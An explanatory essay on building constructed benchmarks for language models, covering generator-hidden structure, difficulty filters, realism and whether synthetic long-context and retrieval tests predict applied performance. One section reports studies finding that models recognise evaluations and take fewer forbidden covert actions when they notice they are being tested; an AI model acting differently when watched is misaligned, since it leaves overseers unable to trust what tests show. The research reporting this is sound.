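This kind of difficulty can disappear when models can write and run code. Shu and colleagues gave three models 18 instances of problems with well-known fast algorithms, and the models solved 17 or 18 when they had coding tools. Their actual benchmark therefore uses harder problem types. Each generator makes its instances solvable by building in a special structure, which it doesn't reveal to the tested agent.

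Much of the difficulty depends on keeping that structure secret. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 9 of the 40 tasks that require several rounds of interaction. It passed 22 when the prompt described how the instance was built and suggested a strategy, but still only 9 when the prompt gave general advice about the type of problem. The suggested strategy may account for some of the gain. The code is also public, so later models could learn the hidden structures from it.

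### Problems that are hard for their own author

If a language model writes a difficult test problem and then solves it to get the answer key, the test contains a problem the model can already solve. Patel and colleagues designed CHASE to avoid this. They start with an easy problem and a known answer, then make the problem harder by hiding parts of the solution. In CHASE-QA, they scatter the points that make up the answer across documents. They also applied the idea to arithmetic and code.

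CHASE-Math takes a problem whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens and adds the sentence that Jill has three times as many. The new question is how many pens Jill has, and the answer is 12. The new problem doesn't state the number 4, so the tested model has to work it out first. The pipeline repeats this to make chains of up to eight problems. At every extension, two other models must get the stored answer, which is much easier than solving the whole chain.

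In CHASE-Code, a model writes a main function that calls at least four existing helper functions. The pipeline scatters these helpers among 100 irrelevant functions, and the tested model must write the main function from a description.

For comparison, Patel and colleagues also prompted models directly to write 100 challenging math problems and 100 challenging document questions. They found errors, such as vague wording or a wrong answer, in 34 of the math problems, and considered a full check of the document questions impractical. The directly prompted problems were also much easier, as these accuracy scores (in percent) show.

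| Model | Document questions, direct | CHASE-QA | Math, direct | CHASE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 55.3 | 88.9 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 36.1 | 82.5 | 64.2 |

The comparison covers only one way of prompting for each task, and newer models would probably make fewer errors. But *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weaknesses in benchmarks made by prompting GPT-4o mini directly. They had more wrong answers and less variety than benchmarks written by people, and their difficulty was poorly controlled.

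GPT-4o mini was particularly poor at judging difficulty. On language-understanding questions, the difficulty it aimed for had almost no correlation with how often other models failed, and its ratings of finished questions had a correlation of only 0.089. The correlation rose to 0.415 when Yuan and colleagues instead had GPT-4o mini answer each question several times and counted how often it disagreed with the stored answer. However, a model also disagrees with the stored answer when that answer is wrong, so this method can make a faulty question appear hard. Yuan and colleagues added a step in which the model compares the reasoning behind the two answers, but their finished benchmarks still had slightly more wrong answers than human-written ones.

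### Filtering against one model

CHASE is difficult partly because it hides parts of the solution and partly because Patel and colleagues removed many problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. For CHASE-QA, they tested the model twice on 1,000 questions and discarded a random half of those it got right both times, which left 671. If no other step removed questions, GPT-4o-mini had answered about 658 correctly both times, so its accuracy was at least 66% before the filter, compared with 50.2% on the final benchmark. For CHASE-Math, they dropped about three quarters of the problems it could solve, which reduced the set from around 1,500 problems to 500. They applied the same proportions to the directly prompted problems, so the filter doesn't explain the gap in the table above.

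Such a filter biases the scores against the model it uses. Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 problems, and their mistakes are unrelated. The author discards half of the problems that A solves, leaving 65. A now scores 35 out of 65, or 54%, while B still solves about 70%. The filter creates a 16-point gap between equally good models. If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A, it also drops to 54%, so the filter lowers a model's score more when its mistakes are similar to A's.

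This makes some of the CHASE results hard to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 55.1% on CHASE-QA, about five points more than GPT-4o-mini. But the filter lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by around 16 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by an unknown amount, so the result doesn't show which is better at the unfiltered task. Because the discarding was random, anyone with a published list of the remaining problems that GPT-4o-mini solved twice could count each one double to estimate the scores on the original set.

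Filtering out problems that a model solves also raises the share of faulty ones, because models usually fail problems whose stored answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 problems are faulty, and the filter model solves 80% of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones. If the author drops every solved problem, 5 faulty and 19 sound problems remain, so the faulty share rises to 21%. If the author drops only half of the solved problems, the share rises to 8%. The final check for errors should therefore come after any filter that selects for difficulty.

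### Shortcuts and home advantages

A generator can also leave clues that let a model find the answer without the skill the task is meant to test. LongWeave's sales script probably does this, because the employee it favours tends to have the most transactions as well as the highest revenue. A model can often name the top seller by counting rows, although it still has to add up the sales to give the right amount.

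*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about sensor data from industrial robots, has almost 70,000 questions based on only 21 templates, so a model might learn to answer from the wording. To test for this, the developers replace the sensor data with uninformative noise. If a model can still answer a question, the question doesn't test whether it understands the data. The developers also compiled a subset of 3,000 questions in which the answers to each template are balanced, so that a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer.

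A simple method can reveal similar problems. The developers fitted straight lines to the sensor readings and used them to answer the numerical questions. On questions about predicting a robot's movement, this method scored 37 percentage points above the estimated level of chance. They conclude that the scoring accepts answers within too wide a margin, which made the estimate wrong and somewhat inflates all the models' scores on that part of the benchmark.

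The model that writes the questions may also have an advantage when answering them, because it asks about things it knows and is likely to understand its own ambiguous wording. CHASE shows little sign of this, since GPT-4o wrote and judged CHASE-QA but came second to Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the filter against a smaller model from GPT-4o's family may have hidden an advantage.

The model that checks the questions can also gain an advantage. In CHASE-Code, Gemini 1.5 Flash received each problem with only the relevant helper functions, and the pipeline used its solution to check that the description was clear enough. This check favours problems that a Gemini model can solve once it has found the right functions. Gemini 1.5 Pro then came first, with 41% on algorithms compared with 25.6% for the best model from another company. Patel and colleagues credit the Gemini models' skill with long inputs.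 This skill is probably part of the reason, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also led on CHASE-QA, where an OpenAI model did the checking. To separate these effects, researchers would have to let several models write and check questions for the same task, then test every model on every set.

### Fresh problems from a known generator

Researchers often cite the ability to produce new problems as a reason for using generators. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a single problem can't show much about an algorithm, because the programmer can build the solution into the algorithm. New problems prevent this, and in PhantomWiki they also prevent the use of memorised answers. In Shu and colleagues' benchmark, a new random seed changes each problem but keeps its difficulty about the same.

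A new seed doesn't change the generator, however, and a model can learn how that generator's problems tend to look. In the integration study, the backward-trained model solved 99.7% of backward problems that weren't in its training set. Its weakness showed only when it was tested on problems from a different generator.

Patel and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to write and check about 10,000 math problems with their CHASE pipeline, then fine-tuned three small models on them. Accuracy on CHASE-Math rose from 30% to 34.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.3% to 4.7% for Mistral-7B and from 12.7% to 15.3% for Qwen2-7B.

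These gains are small, but the training problems came from a weak model, while GPT-4o-mini had written the benchmark. A developer who wanted a high score could run the published code with GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model and train on far more problems. The experiment shows that weak models can't easily learn to pass CHASE-Math from problems that weak models wrote. It doesn't show that scores would stay low if a developer used this stronger approach.

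Practice on generated problems can also teach something useful. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a study guide based on its attempts at their abstract problems, then gave the guide to GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra passed 51% of 48 tasks that use real verification tools, compared with 36% when it used a guide written without such attempts. On two outside benchmarks, it gained only four to five points. A higher score after practice may therefore reflect both general skill and familiarity with the generator, and testing on new seeds can't separate the two.

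Renewing the problems can also make scores harder to compare over time. If Patel and colleagues reran their pipeline using a 2026 model to write and filter the problems, the new problems would be hard in different ways and for different models. A lower score on the new version could mean the problems were harder, so the researchers would have to run some of the same models on both versions to check.

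## Realism and whether results carry over to natural tasks

Few people care for its own sake whether a model can write up an invented shop's sales. They hope that a model which does well on constructed tasks will also do well at real work. One reason to expect this is that the test resembles the work, but "realistic" is too vague to check as a whole. Four parts of realism are easier to check separately:

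- The request: would anyone ask for this, in these words?
- The material: does it look like what people really have to work with, mistakes included?
- The arrangement of the facts: are they scattered, repeated, outdated or in conflict, as they usually are in a real folder?
- The standard of success: would the person who asked be happy with an output that scores well?

Sutradhar and colleagues, who generate office emails with their WinSyn pipeline, divide the realism of workplace documents further. Causal realism means that events in one document lead to events in others. For example, a customer emails about a bug, a support agent mentions it in a chat, and a developer opens a ticket, but nothing in the records links the three. Statistical realism covers message length, response times and the variety of tone. Pragmatic realism covers what people convey without stating it. Someone who replies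 "sounds good" to everyone makes a commitment and closes the discussion, and a proposal that nobody answers may have been dropped. Realism also depends on which records survive. Emails last but corridor conversations leave only traces, so a real archive contains decisions without their reasons.

Sutradhar and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline emphasises causal structure and consistency and doesn't explicitly model statistical or pragmatic realism. This suits a benchmark that needs an answer key. A diary entry can record who approved a layout, and a checker can check the emails against that entry. Writing a verifier for what a colleague's silence meant is much harder, because two careful readers may disagree.

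### LongWeave's biographies and sales reports

Xiao and colleagues present LongWeave as combining real-world relevance with verifiability. The table shows how the four parts of realism apply to the sample prompts for two LongWeave tasks.

| | Biography | Sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Writing a life from notes is normal, but not about 1,024 words from seven facts | A monthly report is normal, but few managers supply 20 questions with it |
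| Material | Loosely connected facts, some of them implausible together | One tidy table |
| Arrangement of facts | Each fact appears once and counts equally | Spread over 200 transactions, with no competing version |
| Standard of success | Every fact is present; style is ignored | Every question is answered, with the right figures |

The biography's material is its weakest part. Cathy Allen's manifesto about "E-Markets" dates from 1874, but the other two people in her story were born in the twentieth century. A human biographer would suspect a mistake in the notes, but a model gets full marks for repeating them. A biographer would also leave out a retail merchandiser's class background, but a model that does so loses a point. The task tests whether a model can work a list of facts into a text, which is a useful skill but only a small part of writing a biography.

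LongWeave's sales report is closer to real work, because people do write such reports and a manager would care whether the total is right. It differs from real work mainly in leaving out what comes before the arithmetic, such as handling refunds, duplicate orders and inconsistent tables. SynthCorp's simulated companies, where an overwritten membership table misled Claude Opus 5.5, are more realistic in this respect. LongWeave's prompt also lists what the report should cover, and deciding that is part of an analyst's job.

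The claim to bridge realism and verifiability therefore holds for these tasks' subjects and partly for how the sales report is requested and scored, but hardly for the material. Xiao and colleagues also don't test whether LongWeave ranks models in the same order as natural writing tasks would. That comparison matters more than how natural the tasks look, because a test's appearance doesn't determine how well it predicts real performance.

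### Needle tests and applied tasks

Researchers have made this comparison for tests of long inputs. The best-known constructed test is needle-in-a-haystack (2023), in which the model has to find the information in one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long and mostly unrelated text. *RULER* (2024) added harder versions, with several needles, chains of references to follow, and items to count. One of its simplest tasks, reproduced in *Learning how to Forget* (2026), hides a "special magic number" among repeated filler such as "The grass is green." *RULER* tested 17 models, and almost all of them got worse at the harder tasks as the input grew, despite perfect results on the plain needle test.

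Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, tested whether such scores predict performance on more applied tasks, including summarising legal cases, ranking search results and answering questions with citations. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, for 35 models with inputs of 128K tokens. The correlation with each type of applied task was at most 0.8 for the original needle test and below 0.85 for RULER's average score.

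A correlation of 0.8 is less impressive than it may sound, because the models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o and even a crude test would get much of their order right. A test with that correlation can still be badly wrong about particular models, as these HELMET scores at 128K tokens show.

| Model | Needle test | Questions on retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
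|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Three models have perfect needle scores, but only GPT-4o could write answers with reliable citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-57B have almost the same needle score, yet Gemini was the best in the table at ranking passages and Qwen2-57B failed completely. Gemini was generally able to find planted facts despite its low needle score, since it scored 91.0 on HELMET's own set of planted-fact tasks at this length.

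Yen and colleagues attribute the needle test's weak prediction of results on applied tasks partly to its lack of difficulty. Most models got either nearly everything or nearly nothing right, so their scores give little basis for ranking them. A RULER task that surrounds the needle with similar false ones separated the models better, and its results agreed more closely with those on the applied tasks. Making a constructed test harder can therefore improve its predictions, even if the test looks no more natural.

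The applied tasks didn't always predict each other either. Writing with citations, for example, correlated poorly with most other categories. The most dependable predictors were questions about retrieved passages. For most of these questions, Yen and colleagues still plant the answer, but in more realistic surroundings. They insert a real Wikipedia passage that contains the answer at a chosen position among search results that don't contain it.

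*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In its experiments, scores on RULER, on part of HELMET, and on a measure of how well models predict words that depend on distant text were closely correlated. But the models were weak and at an early stage of training, and HELMET includes some RULER tasks. Models that can't yet find a fact in a long text will do badly on all three measures. Stronger models can all do this, so their ranking depends on other abilities.

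*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), an older study, used fully natural material. Readers of recent novels wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, and a model had to judge both correctly. No model with downloadable weights beat chance, although such models did well on constructed tests. The paper argues that the needle in a constructed test is easy to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas a claim about a novel may depend on events throughout the book.

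### Questions that share no words with the answer

A needle is also easy to find when the question repeats its words. A model asked for the special magic number of a certain key can look for the phrase "special magic number". *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a needle test with hardly any overlap in wording between the question and the needle. In one needle, a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

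GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly when the text was very short, but only 69.7% at 32K tokens. To compare models, Modarressi and colleagues calculate an effective length, the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score on very short texts. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 2K tokens on NoLiMa, compared with 64K in RULER's published results. Scores rose again when they put matching words back into the questions, so much of the difficulty came from the missing overlap.

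Later results show that the choice of test can affect which techniques a developer adopts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares ways of improving a model's use of long inputs. At 32K tokens, an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.2% on NoLiMa and 77.0% on a question-answering task. One earlier technique, Ms-PoE, raised the NoLiMa score to 21.7% but lowered the question-answering score to 75.8%. The drop is small and could be noise, but a developer might adopt Ms-PoE after running only NoLiMa and reject it after running only the question-answering task.

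Scores depend on the surrounding text as well as the wording. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the passage with the NoLiMa answer in every input and filled the rest with either random passages or passages that a search had returned for the question. The search results lowered scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the difference grew with the number of passages. In practice, models usually read search results or files on a single subject, so a haystack of random text probably makes the task too easy.

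### The same ranking with different scores

Two tests can rank systems in the same order without giving them similar scores. Suppose three systems correctly answer 40%, 50% and 60% of real users' questions, but 60%, 70% and 80% of constructed questions, because the constructed ones are easier. A company could still use the constructed questions to choose the best of the three, but if it needed at least 75% accuracy, it would deploy a system that gets only 60% on real questions.

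Systems rank differently on constructed and natural questions when the constructed ones help some systems more than others. If the constructed questions raise the weakest system's score by 45 points instead of 20, that system moves from last place to first.

Researchers who evaluate search systems have tested both kinds of agreement, because they need many questions and a relevance label for each document. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) compared how systems ranked on model-written and real questions. Kendall's tau was 0.815 when people labelled the documents for both, so about 91% of pairs of systems were in the same order, assuming no ties. It was 0.857 when a model wrote both the questions and the labels. But with sparse labels, which mark very few documents as relevant, tau for the model-written questions fell to 0.157, or about 58% of pairs. Incomplete labels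 can therefore distort rankings far more than model-written questions do. *SynDL* (2024), a larger synthetic collection, also reached a tau of 0.857.

More recently, *STCALIR* (2026) compared human labels with partly automatic ones for searches in Algerian law. Across 11 search systems, tau was between 0.818 and 0.891, depending on the measure. If there were no ties, only three to five of the 55 pairs of systems changed order. This comparison tests a constructed answer key, not constructed questions. The paper argues that a search benchmark mainly has to compare systems reliably and doesn't need to reproduce their exact scores.

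Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) also examined absolute scores in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, using data from a 2023 TREC evaluation with 51 questions written by humans, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older model. Systems generally scored higher on the synthetic questions. With human labels and other factors held constant, a question by GPT-4 added about 0.06 to a system's score on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 also labelled documents more generously than people did, and on one of two measures it slightly favoured systems built on GPT models. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that such biases matter more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems, although they note that their results come from a single collection.

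Whether the ranking holds also depends on how the systems differ. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents and then have a language model answer from what they find. They used four collections, two public and two from a software company. For each, they compared 94 to 100 human questions with 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents.

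In the first experiment, four systems used the same language model but different search settings. Their rankings on the human and synthetic questions were similar, with an average tau of 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. Four systems make only six pairs, so one swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. In the second experiment, the search settings stayed the same and the language model changed. The rankings on the two sets of questions differed substantially, and tau was negative for some measures. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the synthetic questions required a different kind of answer and that their style favoured certain models.

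All the systems also did worse on the human questions, and two examples suggest why. One human question is how many state parks there are in Virginia. A good answer explains that there were six in 1936 and 38 by 2016. One of GPT-4o's questions is what award the actor Ethan Peck won at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival, which is longer but includes a name, a year and an event to search for. The first passage found was often enough to answer GPT-4o's questions, while most sets of human questions required several passages. GPT-4o had written each question from one document, so the facts needed for an answer were rarely scattered.

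### Injected and real bugs

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. To judge how good a program's tests are, they make small deliberate changes to the program, called mutants, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and count how many the tests catch. The count is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs.

Two older studies are the best-known evidence. Just and colleagues, in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), collected 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. For 73% of them, adding a test that exposed the bug also caught additional mutants. Four years later, Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real bugs among test sets of equal size. Much of the apparent agreement had arisen because larger test sets catch more of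 both.

The same thing could happen with language models. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a constructed test and a natural one may agree when models vary widely in size but disagree about two similar models, which is the comparison people usually need. But these studies looked at sets of program tests, so they don't show whether a model that repairs injected bugs will also repair real ones. LongWeave's style faults are even less like the bugs that programmers struggle with.

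### Models that notice a test

A constructed task may also give a misleading result if the model recognises it as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from benchmarks or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well be better at this.

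Recognising an evaluation matters only if it changes what a model does, as it did in experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that models took fewer forbidden covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated. The researchers altered the reasoning to test whether the link was causal.

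Neither study isolates synthetic text as the cue. Benchmark prompts differ from real ones in many ways, such as multiple-choice formats and unusually neat instructions, and some benchmarks use natural documents throughout. The second study is also about misbehaviour, where a model has a reason to act differently if it infers that it is probably being tested. A model has a less obvious reason to write a better or worse sales report if it identifies the company as invented. To find out whether it does, a researcher could give a model the same request with real and generated documents that contain the same facts, then compare how often it identifies a likely test and how well it does the work.

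### Mixing real and constructed material

Several benchmarks combine natural material with known answers, and each combination has a drawback. The mildest approach uses a real document only as a starting point. Two of the four WinSyn datasets started from real texts, an engineering blog by the payments company Stripe and the release notes of VS Code, while the other two started from newsletters that a model had written. A real text gives the invented project a plausible subject and sequence of events. But release notes list what the team finished and seldom mention abandoned ideas or arguments between colleagues. The model has to invent these, and they are the parts of office life that are hardest to make realistic.

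Another possibility is to change details in a real text. Some of HELMET's tasks use novels in which the characters' names have been replaced, so that a model can't rely on recalling the plot. This preserves the length and complexity of a real book and takes little work. However, the answer key is reliable only if the replacement is thorough. If a nickname or a family connection is left unchanged, the book may contradict itself, or a model may recognise it anyway.

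A different problem with HELMET's retrieved passages is that a supposedly irrelevant one may support the answer in different words. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, check for this in a collection of real documents totalling 326 million tokens. For each question, they retrieve the most similar documents that aren't in the answer key, and a language model sorts them into three groups. If a document contradicts the question or its answer, they drop the question. If a document also supports the answer, they add it to the key. The rest stay as near misses, which look relevant but have, for example, the wrong year or person.

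The near misses are real documents, so the task is much closer to an ordinary search than one padded with random filler. For questions that need one document, the search model Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the right one first 87% of the time in small collections of 64K tokens and 62% in the full collection. For questions that need several, it found all of them in its first ten results 80% of the time in the small collections and 30% in the full one. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop more to the near misses than to the amount of text, but these figures can't separate the two because a larger collection contains more of both.

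Lin and colleagues kept only 483 of their 39,860 initial questions (1.2%) after removing those that were unclear, repetitive or easy, or that failed the check. The check also relies on Qwen3-Embedding-8B to find the similar documents. If that model fails to retrieve a document that supports the answer, the document will be missing from the key, and a better search system that finds it will lose credit.

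*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most natural option, which is to leave the documents alone and have people check the questions and answers. Its documents are real texts of about 8K to 256K tokens in English and Chinese, including news reports, laws, tables and code. Five leading models drafted questions with answers and explained their reasoning, and human annotators chose the best draft for each document and corrected it. This is a form of checklist extraction that is easier for the reviewer, because checking a worked solution takes less effort than reading 256K tokens and devising a question.

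Five models also attempt each finished question, and annotators search the responses for correct points that the stored answer lacks. Two annotators independently check each of the 1,500 items, and another expert decides on any item that either of them questions. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,500 items would contain an error, usually a minor one.

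LongBench Pro is still unnatural in some respects. Models, not users, wrote the questions, and many have multiple-choice answers that no user would supply. The five models that drafted the questions were also used to define the hardest category, "Extreme", which contains items that at most one of them got right. As with other difficulty filters, this category probably contains more than its share of faulty items.

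Free-form answers also bring back the scoring problem that predefined answers were meant to solve, so a real task using a real document may still be scored unreliably. For summaries, half of LongBench Pro's score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Yen and colleagues show that this kind of measure can be misleading. On summaries of legal cases at 128K tokens, ROUGE-L gave Llama-3.1-8B 24.7 points and GPT-4o 23.8, while their own method, which checks individual claims against a reference summary, gave them 38.8 and 53.5. LongBench Pro reduces the problem by using three reference summaries and a second measure based on meaning.

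### Tests that isolate one weakness

A constructed task doesn't have to resemble ordinary work if its purpose is to find out why models fail. NoLiMa's sentence about Yuki is as artificial as RULER's magic numbers, but it lets Modarressi and colleagues change only the wording of the question while keeping the needle, the surrounding text and the length the same. With natural documents, a question that shared fewer words with the text would usually differ in other ways too, and nobody could tell which difference caused the lower score.

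*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses NoLiMa's method to build texts of 10,000 to a million characters, and requires the model to cite the sentences that support its answer. A correct answer with the wrong citation suggests that the model guessed or relied on what it already knew. In one version, a second needle states the missing link, and in another, that link contradicts real-world facts. In an invented example, the text places the Semper Opera House in Hamburg. If the model then names Yuki as the character who has been to Hamburg, it used the text. Real documents contain too few such contradictions to build a test from.

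A diagnostic test can show that a model has a weakness, but not how often the weakness matters. A model with a poor NoLiMa score may still serve its users well if most real questions share words with the documents that answer them. Checking whether they do would require a sample of real questions.

A more serious objection is that people end up measuring whatever is easy to plant. Names, numbers and positions are easy to plant and check, so constructed benchmarks are full of them. Yen and colleagues found that most developers of long-context models reported results on synthetic tasks, while few reported any on applications such as ranking passages or citing sources. Synthetic results alone could therefore make Llama-3.1-8B look fully capable at 128K tokens, where it had a perfect needle score but could hardly cite anything correctly. Similarly, WinSyn's questions can depend on who approved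 a layout but can hardly depend on what an unanswered email meant, although an employee may need to know both.

Yen and colleagues deal with this by choosing synthetic tasks that correlate well with applied ones. They kept several of RULER's harder tasks and left out the plain needle test. Everyday testing can then still use planted answers, which are easy to produce and can be scored exactly. But somebody has to build and score the applied tasks first, and repeat the comparison as models improve, because a synthetic task that separates models well one year may be too easy for all of them the next.
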